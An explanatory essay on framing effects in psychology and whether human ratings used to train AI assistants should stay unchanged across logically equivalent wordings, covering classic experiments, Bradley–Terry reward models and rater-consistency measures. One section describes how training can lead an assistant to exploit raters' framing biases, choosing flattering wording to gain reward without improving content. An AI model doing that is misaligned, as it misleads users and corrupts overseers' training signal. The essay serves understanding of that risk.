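# Whether human ratings of AI outputs should be invariant to logically equivalent wording

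## How equivalent wording can change a judgement, and where wording enters AI ratings

If a policy leaves 90% of the workforce in jobs, it leaves 10% without them. People still tend to judge the policy differently depending on which figure they read. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgement or choice caused by describing the same facts in different but equivalent words. Developers train AI assistants partly on the judgements of raters, the people who score or compare the assistants' answers. When equivalent wordings lead to different ratings, those differences enter the training data. Whether they belong there depends on whether they are mistakes, sensible reactions to the writer's choice of words, or signs that the rater had no settled view to report.

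### The employment study

In *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, Quattrone and Tversky (1988) asked people to choose between two economic programmes, one of which had higher employment but also higher inflation. One group read the unemployment figures for each programme, while another read the equivalent employment figures.

| | Inflation | Unemployment wording | Share choosing it | Employment wording | Share choosing it |
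|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 12% | 10% unemployed | 36% | 90% employed | 54% |
| Programme B | 17% | 5% unemployed | 64% | 95% employed | 46% |

*Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015) reprints the question and reports the choices of 126 participants. Nearly two thirds chose B when shown unemployment figures, while a small majority chose A when shown employment figures.

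Quattrone and Tversky attribute the effect to ratios. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% doubles the rate, while a fall in employment from 95% to 90% is proportionally small, although the same people lose their jobs either way. The loss of employment therefore seems larger in the first version than in the second. The five extra points of inflation look the same in both, so they count for relatively more in the second.

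The employment wording described both programmes positively, so the usual account of framing, in which a positive description makes an option more attractive, does not by itself explain why anyone would switch. Programme A gained from this wording and B lost, since in a choice between two options one can gain only at the other's expense. Even specialists blur this point. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) cites the study when he suggests that people may think better of a programme with 95% employment than of one with 5% unemployment, but in Quattrone and Tversky's data that programme lost 18 points when people read about employment.

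The result is also less certain than its fame suggests. When Kuehnhanss and colleagues put the unaltered question to 127 students and professionals, 53% chose B in the unemployment version and 44% in the employment version. The gap was in the same direction as the original but half the size, and it was not statistically significant. An error in assigning people to versions left groups as uneven as 40 and 87, and the test statistics reported for this question match that split. A rough calculation suggests that groups of that size would fail to detect a true 18-point shift about half the time, so the failed replication is weak evidence against the effect. The original is not strong evidence for it either, because with 126 people in two equal groups, an 18-point gap would only just be statistically significant. The employment question is therefore a clear example of a framing effect but a poor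 guide to how large such effects are.

### Equivalence and invariance

Two descriptions are logically equivalent when each must be true if the other is. The employment question meets this standard because both of its figures are shares of the workforce. Everyday statistics often fail to meet it. For example, the "employment rate" in a news report is usually a share of the working-age population, including students and stay-at-home parents, so 90% employment in that sense isn't equivalent to 10% unemployment. Anyone who tests raters with wordings that are meant to be equivalent first has to check that they are.

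Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should receive the same judgements. Write r(d) for the rating a person gives to an option under the description d. Then:

If d and d′ describe the same option, r(d) = r(d′).

A framing effect violates this equation. In Druckman's minimal example, someone prefers policy A when asked "A or B?" and policy B when asked "B or A?". He asks what a government should do with such answers, and a developer who collects ratings could ask the same.

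The equation concerns one person, but most of the evidence concerns groups, because researchers usually show each wording to different people. They measure the average shift, which is the difference between the mean ratings of the two wordings. Without sampling error, an average shift of 18 points would mean that at least 18 in 100 people would have answered differently under the other wording. The true number could be much higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Some cancelling may have happened in the rerun by Kuehnhanss and colleagues, where men and women leaned slightly in opposite directions. The researchers found no explanation for this difference.

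Description invariance applies only to some kinds of framing. Druckman separates equivalence framing from emphasis framing, in which a speaker emphasizes one consideration over another. For example, opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether people hear about free speech or about public safety. Both considerations are real, and it is not inconsistent to give weight to the one under discussion. Some survey results are harder to classify. In the mid-1970s, between 44 and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman counts such cases as equivalence framing only where the two wordings are clearly equivalent, and forbidding a speech is arguably harsher than not allowing it.

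### Attributes and gambles

Attribute framing means describing a single feature of something in either positive or negative terms. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, recount an experiment in which participants rated the exam performance of five students on a scale from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Some read that one student, Emily, had 74% correct, and others that she had 26% incorrect. The positive wording drew higher ratings, and the effect was larger among participants who were less at ease with numbers. Of the classic designs, this one looks most like the work of people who rate AI outputs, since they also read about one item and give it a number.

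Risky-choice framing means describing the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses. The standard case is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease will kill 600 people unless the government adopts one of two programmes. In the first version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In the second version, 400 people die under the sure programme, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Both programmes in both versions average 200 survivors and 400 deaths. The sure programme was chosen by 72% of people who read about lives saved, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

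Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoiding risk when they see gains and accepting it when they see losses. The wording sets the reference point. "Saved" encourages people to compare the outcome with 600 deaths, so they see a gain, while "die" encourages them to compare it with no deaths, so they see a loss.

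The evidence is stronger for the disease result than for the employment one. Kuehnhanss and colleagues, with the same 127 people, found that 62% chose the sure programme when it was described in lives saved and 30% when it was described in deaths. They also asked about a state-controlled industry that is about to lose its production controls. The government can either guarantee that two thirds of the workers keep their jobs or take a gamble with a two-in-three chance that all of them do. The sure option drew 78% when it was described as two thirds keeping their jobs and 52% when it was described as one third losing them. More qualified participants were not consistently less affected by the wording, so hiring expert raters may not solve the problem.

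Equivalent wordings can differ only in how they express a number, with no difference in tone. In *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences*, Pedersen (2016) had about a thousand Danes weigh better school completion against higher taxes. Some saw the tax rise as 250 kroner a month and others as 3,000 kroner a year. The number of young people without an education appeared either as 8 in every 100 or as 5,600 out of 70,000. He reports large effects on policy preferences, largely regardless of how well people handled numbers. This is in tension with the exam experiment, where numerical skill did help. It also widens the problem, because an AI assistant that answers questions about money or risk has to choose a unit every time.

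In a later paper, Tversky and Kahneman judged departures from the rules of rational choice too systematic to dismiss as random error. This matters for training because a shift in the same direction among most raters does not average out over many ratings, as random errors tend to.

### How ratings train an assistant

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or they score a single answer. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. After the first step, no human needs to look at any particular answer, so training relies on what the reward model has learned about raters.

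Comparisons have to become numbers somewhere, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a reward r and makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

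A framing effect can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose that one answer recommends programme B and another recommends programme A, and that raters split as Quattrone and Tversky's participants did. When the policies are described with unemployment figures, 64% prefer the answer for B, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.58. When the same policies are described with employment figures, 46% prefer it, and it trails by about 0.16.

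The formula uses only the differences between rewards. If a wording makes raters like both answers more by the same amount, the effect will show up in separate scores for each answer but not in a comparison between them. The reward model can respond only to the text it receives, which normally includes the prompt and the answer but not the instructions on the rater's screen.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the whole procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Framing effects cast doubt on the first two assumptions. Ghafouri and colleagues count consistency across equivalent wordings as one mark of a genuine preference, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better than the other. Their doubts concern value-laden and ambiguous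 judgements, and a choice between inflation and jobs is one.

### Three places where wording can vary

Wording can vary first in the question put to the rater. Suppose the rating form includes a short briefing on the two programmes, which the developer words in terms of unemployment for some raters and employment for others. All raters see the same user prompt and the same answers. If their ratings differ, the reward model can't attribute the difference to the briefing, which isn't part of its input, so it learns a compromise. With the shares above and equal numbers of raters on each version, 55% overall would prefer the answer for B. The reward model would then score that answer about 0.2 higher, a lead that matches neither group's preferences. If every rater had the same briefing, the reward model would learn the preference that briefing produced, and nothing in the data would show that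 another briefing could have reversed it.

The second place wording enters is the user's prompt. One user asks whether a city should accept 12% inflation to keep unemployment at 10%, and another asks whether it should accept 12% inflation to keep employment at 90%. The assistant gives both the identical reply. One rater may find it complacent as an answer to the first question, while another finds it reasonable as an answer to the second. Here the reward model does receive the wording, so it can learn to reward the same reply differently after different prompts. Training an assistant on those rewards would then encourage it to give the two users different advice about the same city.

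The wording of the rated answer can also vary. If a user asks what programme A would do, the assistant can reply that 90% of the workforce would have jobs or that 10% would not. Raters who compare the two replies can see that both state the same facts. If their ratings were invariant to wording, they would prefer each reply half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the first, the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher, and training pushes the assistant towards the more positive figure whenever it could give either.

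This third place differs from the others in what the rater is judging. In the employment study, people chose a policy, and the words only described it. A rater of AI answers judges the words themselves, and one reply may be better than another that states the same fact, for instance because the user asked about unemployment. In that case, a rater can mark down "90% employed" without having changed her mind about anything. The invariance equation applies easily to her opinion of the policy, but it is harder to say whether it should apply to her opinion of the reply.

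How raters should respond when the wording changes but the facts don't, and how much their shifting ratings harm training, are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A rater could be at fault and the harm trivial, or every rater could behave sensibly and the assistant could still learn a habit that nobody wanted.

There are three positions on the first question. The first is that a rating should not change between logically equivalent wordings, so a change is an error, because the rater is still judging the same thing. The second is that a rater may reasonably respond to wording, because a speaker's choice of words can reveal what the speaker knows or thinks. Two logically equivalent descriptions can therefore lead a listener to infer different things, in which case they are not information equivalent. The third is that the change shows the rater had no settled preference and formed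 one from whatever the question brought to mind.

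## The case that ratings should not change with equivalent wording

On the strict view, preferences are about outcomes rather than how they are described. A patient with lung cancer cares how long she will live and in what condition. Whether her doctor says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 die, her prospects are the same, so the wording gives her no reason to change her mind. Tversky and Kahneman defend description invariance on this ground in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*.

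Tversky and Kahneman rank this rule, description invariance, among four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They regard only two of the four as essential: description invariance and dominance, the rule that people should take an option that is better in some circumstance and at least as good in every other. Many theorists had already given up the weakest assumption, which says that people should ignore any circumstance in which all their options lead to the same result. Transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) is also open to question. Theorists rarely stated description invariance because it was built into their notation. They represented a gamble as a list of prizes and probabilities, which leaves out how the gamble is worded.

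Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, likewise treat invariance as a criterion of rational choice. McKenzie, Sher et al. (2025), who criticize this criterion in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that many of their colleagues consider it "normatively unassailable".

The lung cancer case comes from an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, which Tversky and Kahneman retell. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Only 18% of people who read these figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same figures stated as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Two patients can reasonably choose differently, since radiation is safer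 at first and surgery has the higher survival rate after five years. It is harder to defend one patient who would choose surgery after reading the survival figures and radiation after reading the death figures, because only the wording differs.

Sometimes people answer two wordings of the same question in ways that no policy could satisfy together. A government can build a tax table around childless families and give parents an exemption, or build it around families with two children and charge childless couples a premium. The exemption and the premium are both the difference between what the two kinds of family pay at a given income. The economist Thomas Schelling found that his students rejected a larger exemption for rich parents than for poor ones, but favoured a larger premium on the childless rich than on the childless poor. They had both rejected and favoured a larger difference for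 the rich, so no tax table could follow both answers.

Tversky and Kahneman compare such reversals to a view of mountains. If two peaks seem to swap heights as a hiker walks, he knows that at least one of his impressions was wrong, even without a map. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because an option's attractiveness, unlike a peak's height, has no true value to measure. McKenzie and colleagues say the argument needs two assumptions instead, that a person's values rank all the options and that neither wording tells her anything relevant that the other doesn't. If both hold, then, barring exact ties, one option is best for her, and if she answers differently under the two wordings, at least one answer is wrong. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but anyone who accepts them has little room to reject the conclusion.

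### Who decides what is equivalent

Researchers have argued for decades over whether the classic pairs of descriptions mean the same thing. For example, some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. In a passage from 2000 that McKenzie and colleagues quote, Kahneman leaves the question to the person choosing. After considering both versions, she decides whether they differ enough to justify different choices. If she decides they don't but has made different choices, she is inconsistent by her own standard, without what Kahneman calls a "judgment from on high" about equivalence.

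Tversky and Kahneman's earlier work already contained part of this idea. They applied invariance to descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as versions of the same problem, and they held that her choices should match whether or not she had reflected. In the lenient version, her judgment about whether the problems are the same is final.

This makes the principle easier to defend, but it also narrows what counts as an error. Someone who sees both wordings and stands by both answers has not made one. The evidence on how many people would do so is mixed. The lenient version also can't be used to find an error by someone who has seen only one wording, as is the case for most participants in framing experiments and probably most raters. To apply it, a developer would have to show a rater both wordings and ask whether the difference should matter. The rater would be admitting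 an error if she said she had misjudged one of the replies, but not if she said one of them suited the user's question better.

### The dominance example

The disease problem shows that wording can reverse a choice, but neither choice leaves anyone plainly worse off. Tversky and Kahneman also devised a problem in which the same attitudes to gains and losses cost people money. They asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then make both.

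- In the first decision, option A was a sure gain of $240, and option B was a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
- In the second, option C was a sure loss of $750, and option D was a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most students were cautious about gains but took risks to avoid losses, with 84% choosing A and 87% choosing D. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but a student who takes both gains $240 for certain and has a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so she finishes either $240 ahead or $760 behind. A student who takes B and C loses $750 for certain and has a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, so she finishes either $250 ahead or $750 behind.

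| Combination | Result with 25% chance | Result with 75% chance | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | $240 ahead | $760 behind | 73% |
| B and C | $250 ahead | $750 behind | 3% |

The odds are the same in both rows, and B and C together pay $10 more in each column. When the researchers showed another 86 people the two pairs already combined, all of them chose B and C.

A student who takes A and D loses the $10 in the first decision. B pays $250 on average, so by taking A she gives up $10 on average in exchange for certainty. C and D both lose $750 on average, but D brings the uncertainty back. Her best and worst results are $1,000 apart, as they would have been with B and C, so she has given up the $10 without reducing her risk.

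For any sum of money, B and C offer at least as good a chance as A and D of finishing with that much or more. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and it is enough to make A and D a bad combination for anyone who prefers more money to less. A lucky student with A and D can still finish ahead of an unlucky one with B and C, because the researchers specify in their later paper that the gambles are independent. If a single draw decided both gambles, A and D would leave her worse off whatever happened.

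Tversky and Kahneman repeated the experiment for real money with 126 new participants, and 60% still chose the inferior combination, while 6% chose the better one. However, they had divided the sums by fifty, and only one participant in ten played the gambles, so the mistake cost those who played 20 cents, or about 2 cents on average. The pattern therefore isn't confined to hypothetical questions, but the result is weak evidence of what people would do with serious money at stake.

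This problem splits one decision into two, whereas the employment question describes a single fact in two ways. Another problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's later paper, comes closer to a pure change of wording. Participants chose between two lotteries, here labelled X and Y, in which the colour of a marble determined the prize.

| Lottery | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
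|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Y | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

Y pays at least as much as X for every colour, and all 88 participants chose it. Another 124 people saw the same lotteries after the researchers had merged colours that carried the same prize. X was now listed as a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. Y was listed as a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. X now had two ways to win and one to lose, while Y had one way to win and two to lose, and 58% chose X. The prizes and their probabilities had not changed, so a majority chose the worse lottery because of how the researchers had laid it out.

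### Which choice was the mistake

In the marble problem, dominance shows that X is the wrong answer, because nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose it. In the problem with two decisions, the mistake is choosing A and D together, although neither choice is a mistake by itself. A student who discovers this can correct the mistake by changing either choice. If she is cautious, she can keep A and switch from D to C, for a certain loss of $510. If she is bold, she can keep D and switch from A to B, which gives her about a 6% chance of gaining $1,000, a 38% chance of breaking even and a 56% chance of losing $1,000. No other combination dominates either of these.

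Tversky and Kahneman concede that a theory whose only requirement is coherent preferences doesn't specify how people should resolve a conflict, only that they must. In the disease problem, they write, it isn't obvious which preference to give up. The same is true of the employment question. Programme A has lower inflation and programme B has higher employment, so neither dominates, and the strict position gives no grounds for trusting one wording over the other.

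Tversky and Kahneman do not call every preference reversal irrational, because looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort and it can be sensible to act on the description at hand. A rater with hundreds of answers to score may therefore not be at fault for rating equivalent answers differently, but the reward model still learns from those ratings.

The dominance argument also concerns a single person. If one student takes A and another takes D, neither has done anything wrong. Most framing experiments compare different people in this way. In Quattrone and Tversky's study, for example, nobody contradicted herself. Two raters who score an answer after reading different briefings haven't contradicted themselves either.

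Pooling their choices can still produce a worse result. Suppose the two students manage separate budgets for the same firm. The firm then holds A and D, when it could have had $10 more at the same odds. A developer who trains one reward model on many raters can face the same problem. If some raters prefer cautious advice in conversations about gains and others prefer bold advice in conversations about losses, an assistant can learn both habits even though no rater was inconsistent. A user who asks it about a bonus one day and a debt the next could then end up with the worse combination by following its advice.

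### From choices to reward models

Developers want a reward model to score what an answer offers the user. Under the strict position, two answers that offer the same thing should receive the same score. If wording alone changes the score, an assistant can earn a higher reward without giving a better answer.

Divide the reward for an answer into two parts:

reward = q + w

Here q is the value of the content, and w is whatever the wording adds or subtracts while the content stays the same. The developer cares about q, but training raises q + w. Suppose one answer about a medicine includes a useful warning that another omits, and the warning adds 0.3 to q. The answer without the warning uses a more positive figure for the same success rate, and raters' response to that wording adds 0.4 to w, the lead that corresponds to a 60% preference. That answer therefore scores 0.1 higher, and the Bradley–Terry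 formula implies that raters will prefer it about 52% of the time, which pushes training towards the less useful answer.

An assistant can also restate a figure in positive terms more easily than it can improve the content of its answer, which may require knowledge it lacks. Tversky and Kahneman describe how, when shops considered charging customers more for paying by card, credit-card industry representatives asked them to call the difference a cash discount instead of a card surcharge. The prices would have been the same, but customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. The industry had reason to care about the label only because it affected customers' judgements. Training can lead an assistant to exploit raters in the same way without anyone intending it, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

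The difficulty is deciding what belongs in q. Tversky and Kahneman note that a description can change how people experience an outcome, and they call the choice of description ethically significant in such cases. A frightened patient may take comfort from reading that 90 of 100 people survive and be distressed to read that 10 die. If so, the two replies have different consequences for her, and a rule about identical outcomes doesn't require raters to score them the same. The strict position is therefore most convincing when a developer asks raters about something that wording can't affect, such as whether a claim is accurate.

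### Consistency as a mark of genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues use invariance to test whether ratings reflect genuine preferences. Drawing on survey research, they expect a genuine preference to be stable over time, survive a change to equivalent wording, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. A single rating can't show whether the rater has a preference, because a rater with no view must still enter a score. A developer has to repeat the question under different conditions and compare the answers.

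Their taxonomy sorts ratings into four types. In each example below, the same person scored an exchange more than once, with identical wording, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
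| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the way of asking, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen the raters |
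| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training, and preserve differences between raters |

The scores alone don't determine which of these types a rating belongs to, so the researchers also judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange. That is why they treat the greeting differently from the question about the celebrity. Other readers might classify some of the ratings differently.

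Ghafouri and colleagues object to variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation, because a reward model shouldn't learn from either. But if a rater prefers one answer to another in 75% of contexts, they regard that as a weak but measurable preference and accept that training on it can be defensible. In practice their position is close to the strict one, but they explain the inconsistency differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's argument, the person has a preference and is at fault for not applying it consistently, while Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the preference is weak or never existed.

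To measure how well a rater's scores survive rewording, they take a set of items that she has scored under two equivalent wordings and compute:

framing consistency = (pairs on which her two scores agree) / (all equivalent pairs she scored)

For a choice between two answers, agreement means choosing the same one both times. On a scale from 0 to 100, it means the two scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 15 points. A rater who stays within 15 points on 17 out of 20 pairs has a framing consistency of 0.85. Developers could combine this figure with similar ones for repeated items and order of presentation, and give less weight to unreliable raters when training the reward model.

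The tolerance keeps small fluctuations from counting against a rater, but it can also hide the shifts that matter most for training. A rater who gave the positive wording 10 extra points every time would have a perfect framing consistency of 1, although a reward model could easily learn her bias. A rater whose scores differed by 20 points on every pair, favouring the positive wording only half the time, would have a framing consistency of 0, although her shifts would largely cancel out over many ratings. The measure identifies raters whose scores move a long way, but a developer needs the average shift to find a wording that moves everyone's scores slightly in the same direction.

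A high consistency score also doesn't prove that a preference is genuine, since a rater who enters 50 for every answer is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Low scores are ambiguous too, because some raters would score the identical item more than 15 points apart on different days, so the wording need not be responsible. A rater who had good reason to infer something from the choice of words would also fail the test as badly as one who was misled by it.

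## The case that raters should respond to wording because it carries information

People don't choose between equivalent wordings at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. Suppose a doctor knows that the standard treatment for a disease keeps 70% of patients alive for five years and that a new one keeps 85% alive. She is more likely to mention the new treatment's 85% survival rate than its 15% death rate, because its survival rate stands out. A patient who knows nothing about the standard treatment can infer from this that the new one is probably better. He could not have inferred this if she had given him the death rate, even though the two rates are equivalent.

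Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the two wordings are information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from one that he could not infer from the other. Logically equivalent wordings may not meet this condition, because a speaker may prefer one wording in some circumstances and the other in the rest. A listener can then infer something about the circumstances from the speaker's choice of wording, which is called information leakage.

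Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information. They accept that anything that follows from "90% of the workforce has a job" also follows from "10% does not", but point out that a speaker can't convey a fact without choosing some wording. The listener learns that the speaker said "90% employed", which does not imply that the speaker said "10% unemployed". They note that a quarter-full cup is also "twice as full as a 1/8-full cup", a description that would make a listener suspect that there was another cup.

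### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a speaker knows that 90% of the workforce would have jobs under some programme, and also knows whether that is above or below the country's usual level. The listener doesn't know the usual level and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. The speaker says "90% employed" 80% of the time if the figure is above the usual level and 50% of the time if it is below. Otherwise the speaker says "10% unemployed". Bayes' rule then gives:

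P(above usual | "90% employed") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

P(above usual | "10% unemployed") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If the listener would rate the programme 7 out of 10 when the figure is above the usual level and 4 when it is below, her expected rating is about 5.8 after hearing "90% employed" and 4.9 after hearing "10% unemployed". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but she would be wrong to rate the programme the same after both. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Sher and McKenzie show that a wording is evidence for a circumstance whenever speakers use it more often in that circumstance than outside it.

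The shift depends on what the listener already knows. If she had been 95% sure that 90% was above the usual level, the choice of wording would have changed her rating by only a quarter of a point. The shift also depends on how the speaker chooses the wording. A speaker who tossed a coin, or who always gave the employment figure, would reveal nothing about the usual level.

Most framing experiments assign the wording at random, so it carries no information, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. But participants don't know this and respond as they would to an ordinary speaker. To explain how a sound habit can fail in a laboratory, McKenzie and colleagues use a drawing of two tables by the psychologist Roger Shepard. The tabletops have identical dimensions on the page, but one looks longer and narrower because the visual system interprets the drawing as a scene with depth. In a real room the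 same process would usually give the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman compared framing effects to an illusion to show that a judgement had gone wrong, but an illusion can also come from a process that normally works well.

### What speakers choose and what listeners infer

In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black and one white. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice towards the rarer colour. When black came up three times, 83% of people with one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people with five. Three black rolls were more than the first group would have expected and fewer than the second would have. A listener who thought the two kinds of die equally likely, and then heard "black came up three out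 of six times", should conclude that there was about a 70% chance that the die had one black side.

People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected. Black is no better than white, so a preference for good news can't explain this result.

Listeners seem to know this about speakers. In a study by McKenzie and Nelson, described by McKenzie and colleagues, participants read someone's description of a glass whose water level had changed. They were more likely to infer that the glass had once been full if the description was "half empty" than if it was "half full". "Half empty" was also the stronger clue. People usually describe containers by how full they are, so a speaker who departs from this habit probably has a reason. Likewise, in the employment example, the less common wording, "10% unemployed", moves the listener's probability by about 21 percentage points,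 while "90% employed" moves it by about 12.

Participants in a written study may guess what the researchers want, so Sher and McKenzie also disguised the question. They gave people a full cup and an empty one, asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full, and questionnaires showed that they didn't realize the researchers were testing how they understood the words. A rater may likewise respond to a real regularity in how people talk without being able to explain her rating.

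A speaker's wording can also reveal their opinion of what they are describing. In a study by Duchon and colleagues, participants playing the supervisors of a research team gave it a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead had participants describe a team to a supervisor, after reading that it was either a group of leading researchers whose successes were revolutionary or hopelessly incompetent. Both teams had the same success rate, but participants were more likely to mention successes rather than failures when describing the excellent team. A supervisor who hears about successes can therefore infer that the speaker probably thinks well of the team. Sher and McKenzie call this signal an implicit recommendation.

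The two teams differed so much that the effect may be much smaller for ordinary teams. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the direction of the shifts in studies like this one, and listeners can still shift their judgment too far in that direction.

### Whether inference produces the effect

Although these are sensible reasons to respond to wording, people may respond to it for other reasons. For example, "lean" may simply make beef sound nicer than "fat" does, without leading anyone to think about how lean other beef is. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate the effect of inference.

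The researchers asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and considering a player whose performance was "quite unusual". Each student in one group read either that he made 40% of his shots or that he missed 60%, then rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs. Everyone in a third group read both descriptions and one estimate from the second group, which the researchers presented as background information about typical players.

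| Group | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the player after reading one wording | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimated the share of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Rated the fully described player, using an estimate from someone who had read this wording | 5.50 | 4.46 |

Everyone in the third group read the same description of the player, so the wording could affect their ratings only through the estimate. Their ratings still differed by about a point. This shift was about two thirds the size of the first group's, and the difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant.

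The experiment shows that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. How much of the ordinary effect they explain is less clear, because the third group was told the typical player's record, while people in the first group may never have thought about typical players. The difference between the estimates was also barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers put back eight people they had excluded. Part of the difference may come from the form of the question. Estimators who had read "made" filled in a percentage of shots made, and those who had read "missed" filled in a percentage missed, so a general tendency to enter numbers slightly below 50 would push the estimates apart in the direction the researchers predicted.

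Leong and colleagues then tested whether people who already know what is typical respond less to wording. They recruited 364 people online, many of them basketball fans, and gave them a six-question quiz about professional basketball. Participants rated a player who "made 60% of his free throws" or "missed 40%". An expert should recognize that this is a poor record under either wording, since only 6 of 122 professional players did worse that season. In the researchers' statistical model, the wording shifted ratings by 2.27 points among people who got no quiz questions right and by 0.56 among those who got all six. The same participants also rated a medical treatment that 85% of patients survived or from which 15% died. The wording shifted those ratings by about 2.4 points whatever the participants' quiz scores, so basketball experts were not generally resistant to wording.

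However, an unplanned analysis found this pattern only among women. Men showed no framing effect on the basketball question at any level of knowledge. Leong and colleagues point out that knowledge could not reduce an effect that men did not show. But if ignorance of typical scores produces the effect, men who knew little about basketball should have shown it too.

If the account is right, expertise protects a rater only when she knows the usual level of the figure in question. A surgeon might know the typical survival rate for one operation but not for another. Such gaps in knowledge could help explain why qualified participants did no better in the studies by McNeil and by Kuehnhanss. Researchers could test the account by telling raters the usual level, which should shrink the shift if raters are using the wording to guess it.

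### When the speaker is a poor guide

"Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the two groups are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 597 American adults a report that girls and boys had performed equally well, and asked which group was naturally more skilled. Some read that girls do as well as boys, and others read that boys do as well as girls. When later asked what had most influenced their answer, 29% of participants didn't point to these comparisons. In that group, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% chose boys when girls were. Among the other participants, the figures were 51% and 29%.

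Holmes and colleagues also tested how well participants could infer a journalist's beliefs from his choice between such sentences, and predict his choice from his beliefs. Participants who had chosen the group their version treated as the standard averaged 80%, compared with 70% for the rest. The difference is modest and doesn't prove that inference caused the answers. But if framing effects came mainly from careless reading, the participants who showed them should have scored lower than the rest.

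Their inference still misled many of them. The report gave them no reason to think boys were more skilled, although the question made them choose one group. Treating boys as the standard may reveal a writer's assumption about boys and girls, but that assumption isn't evidence about their abilities. Participants who recognized the influence of the comparisons were less affected by them when a stereotype was involved, so Holmes and colleagues conclude that people do not always accept what they infer. A listener therefore needs to judge both what the speaker thinks and whether the speaker is in a position to know.

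### The disease problem

All of this evidence concerns single descriptions rather than choices between a sure option and a gamble. Critics of the disease problem have usually objected instead that its two versions don't mean the same thing. McKenzie and colleagues review several of their arguments.

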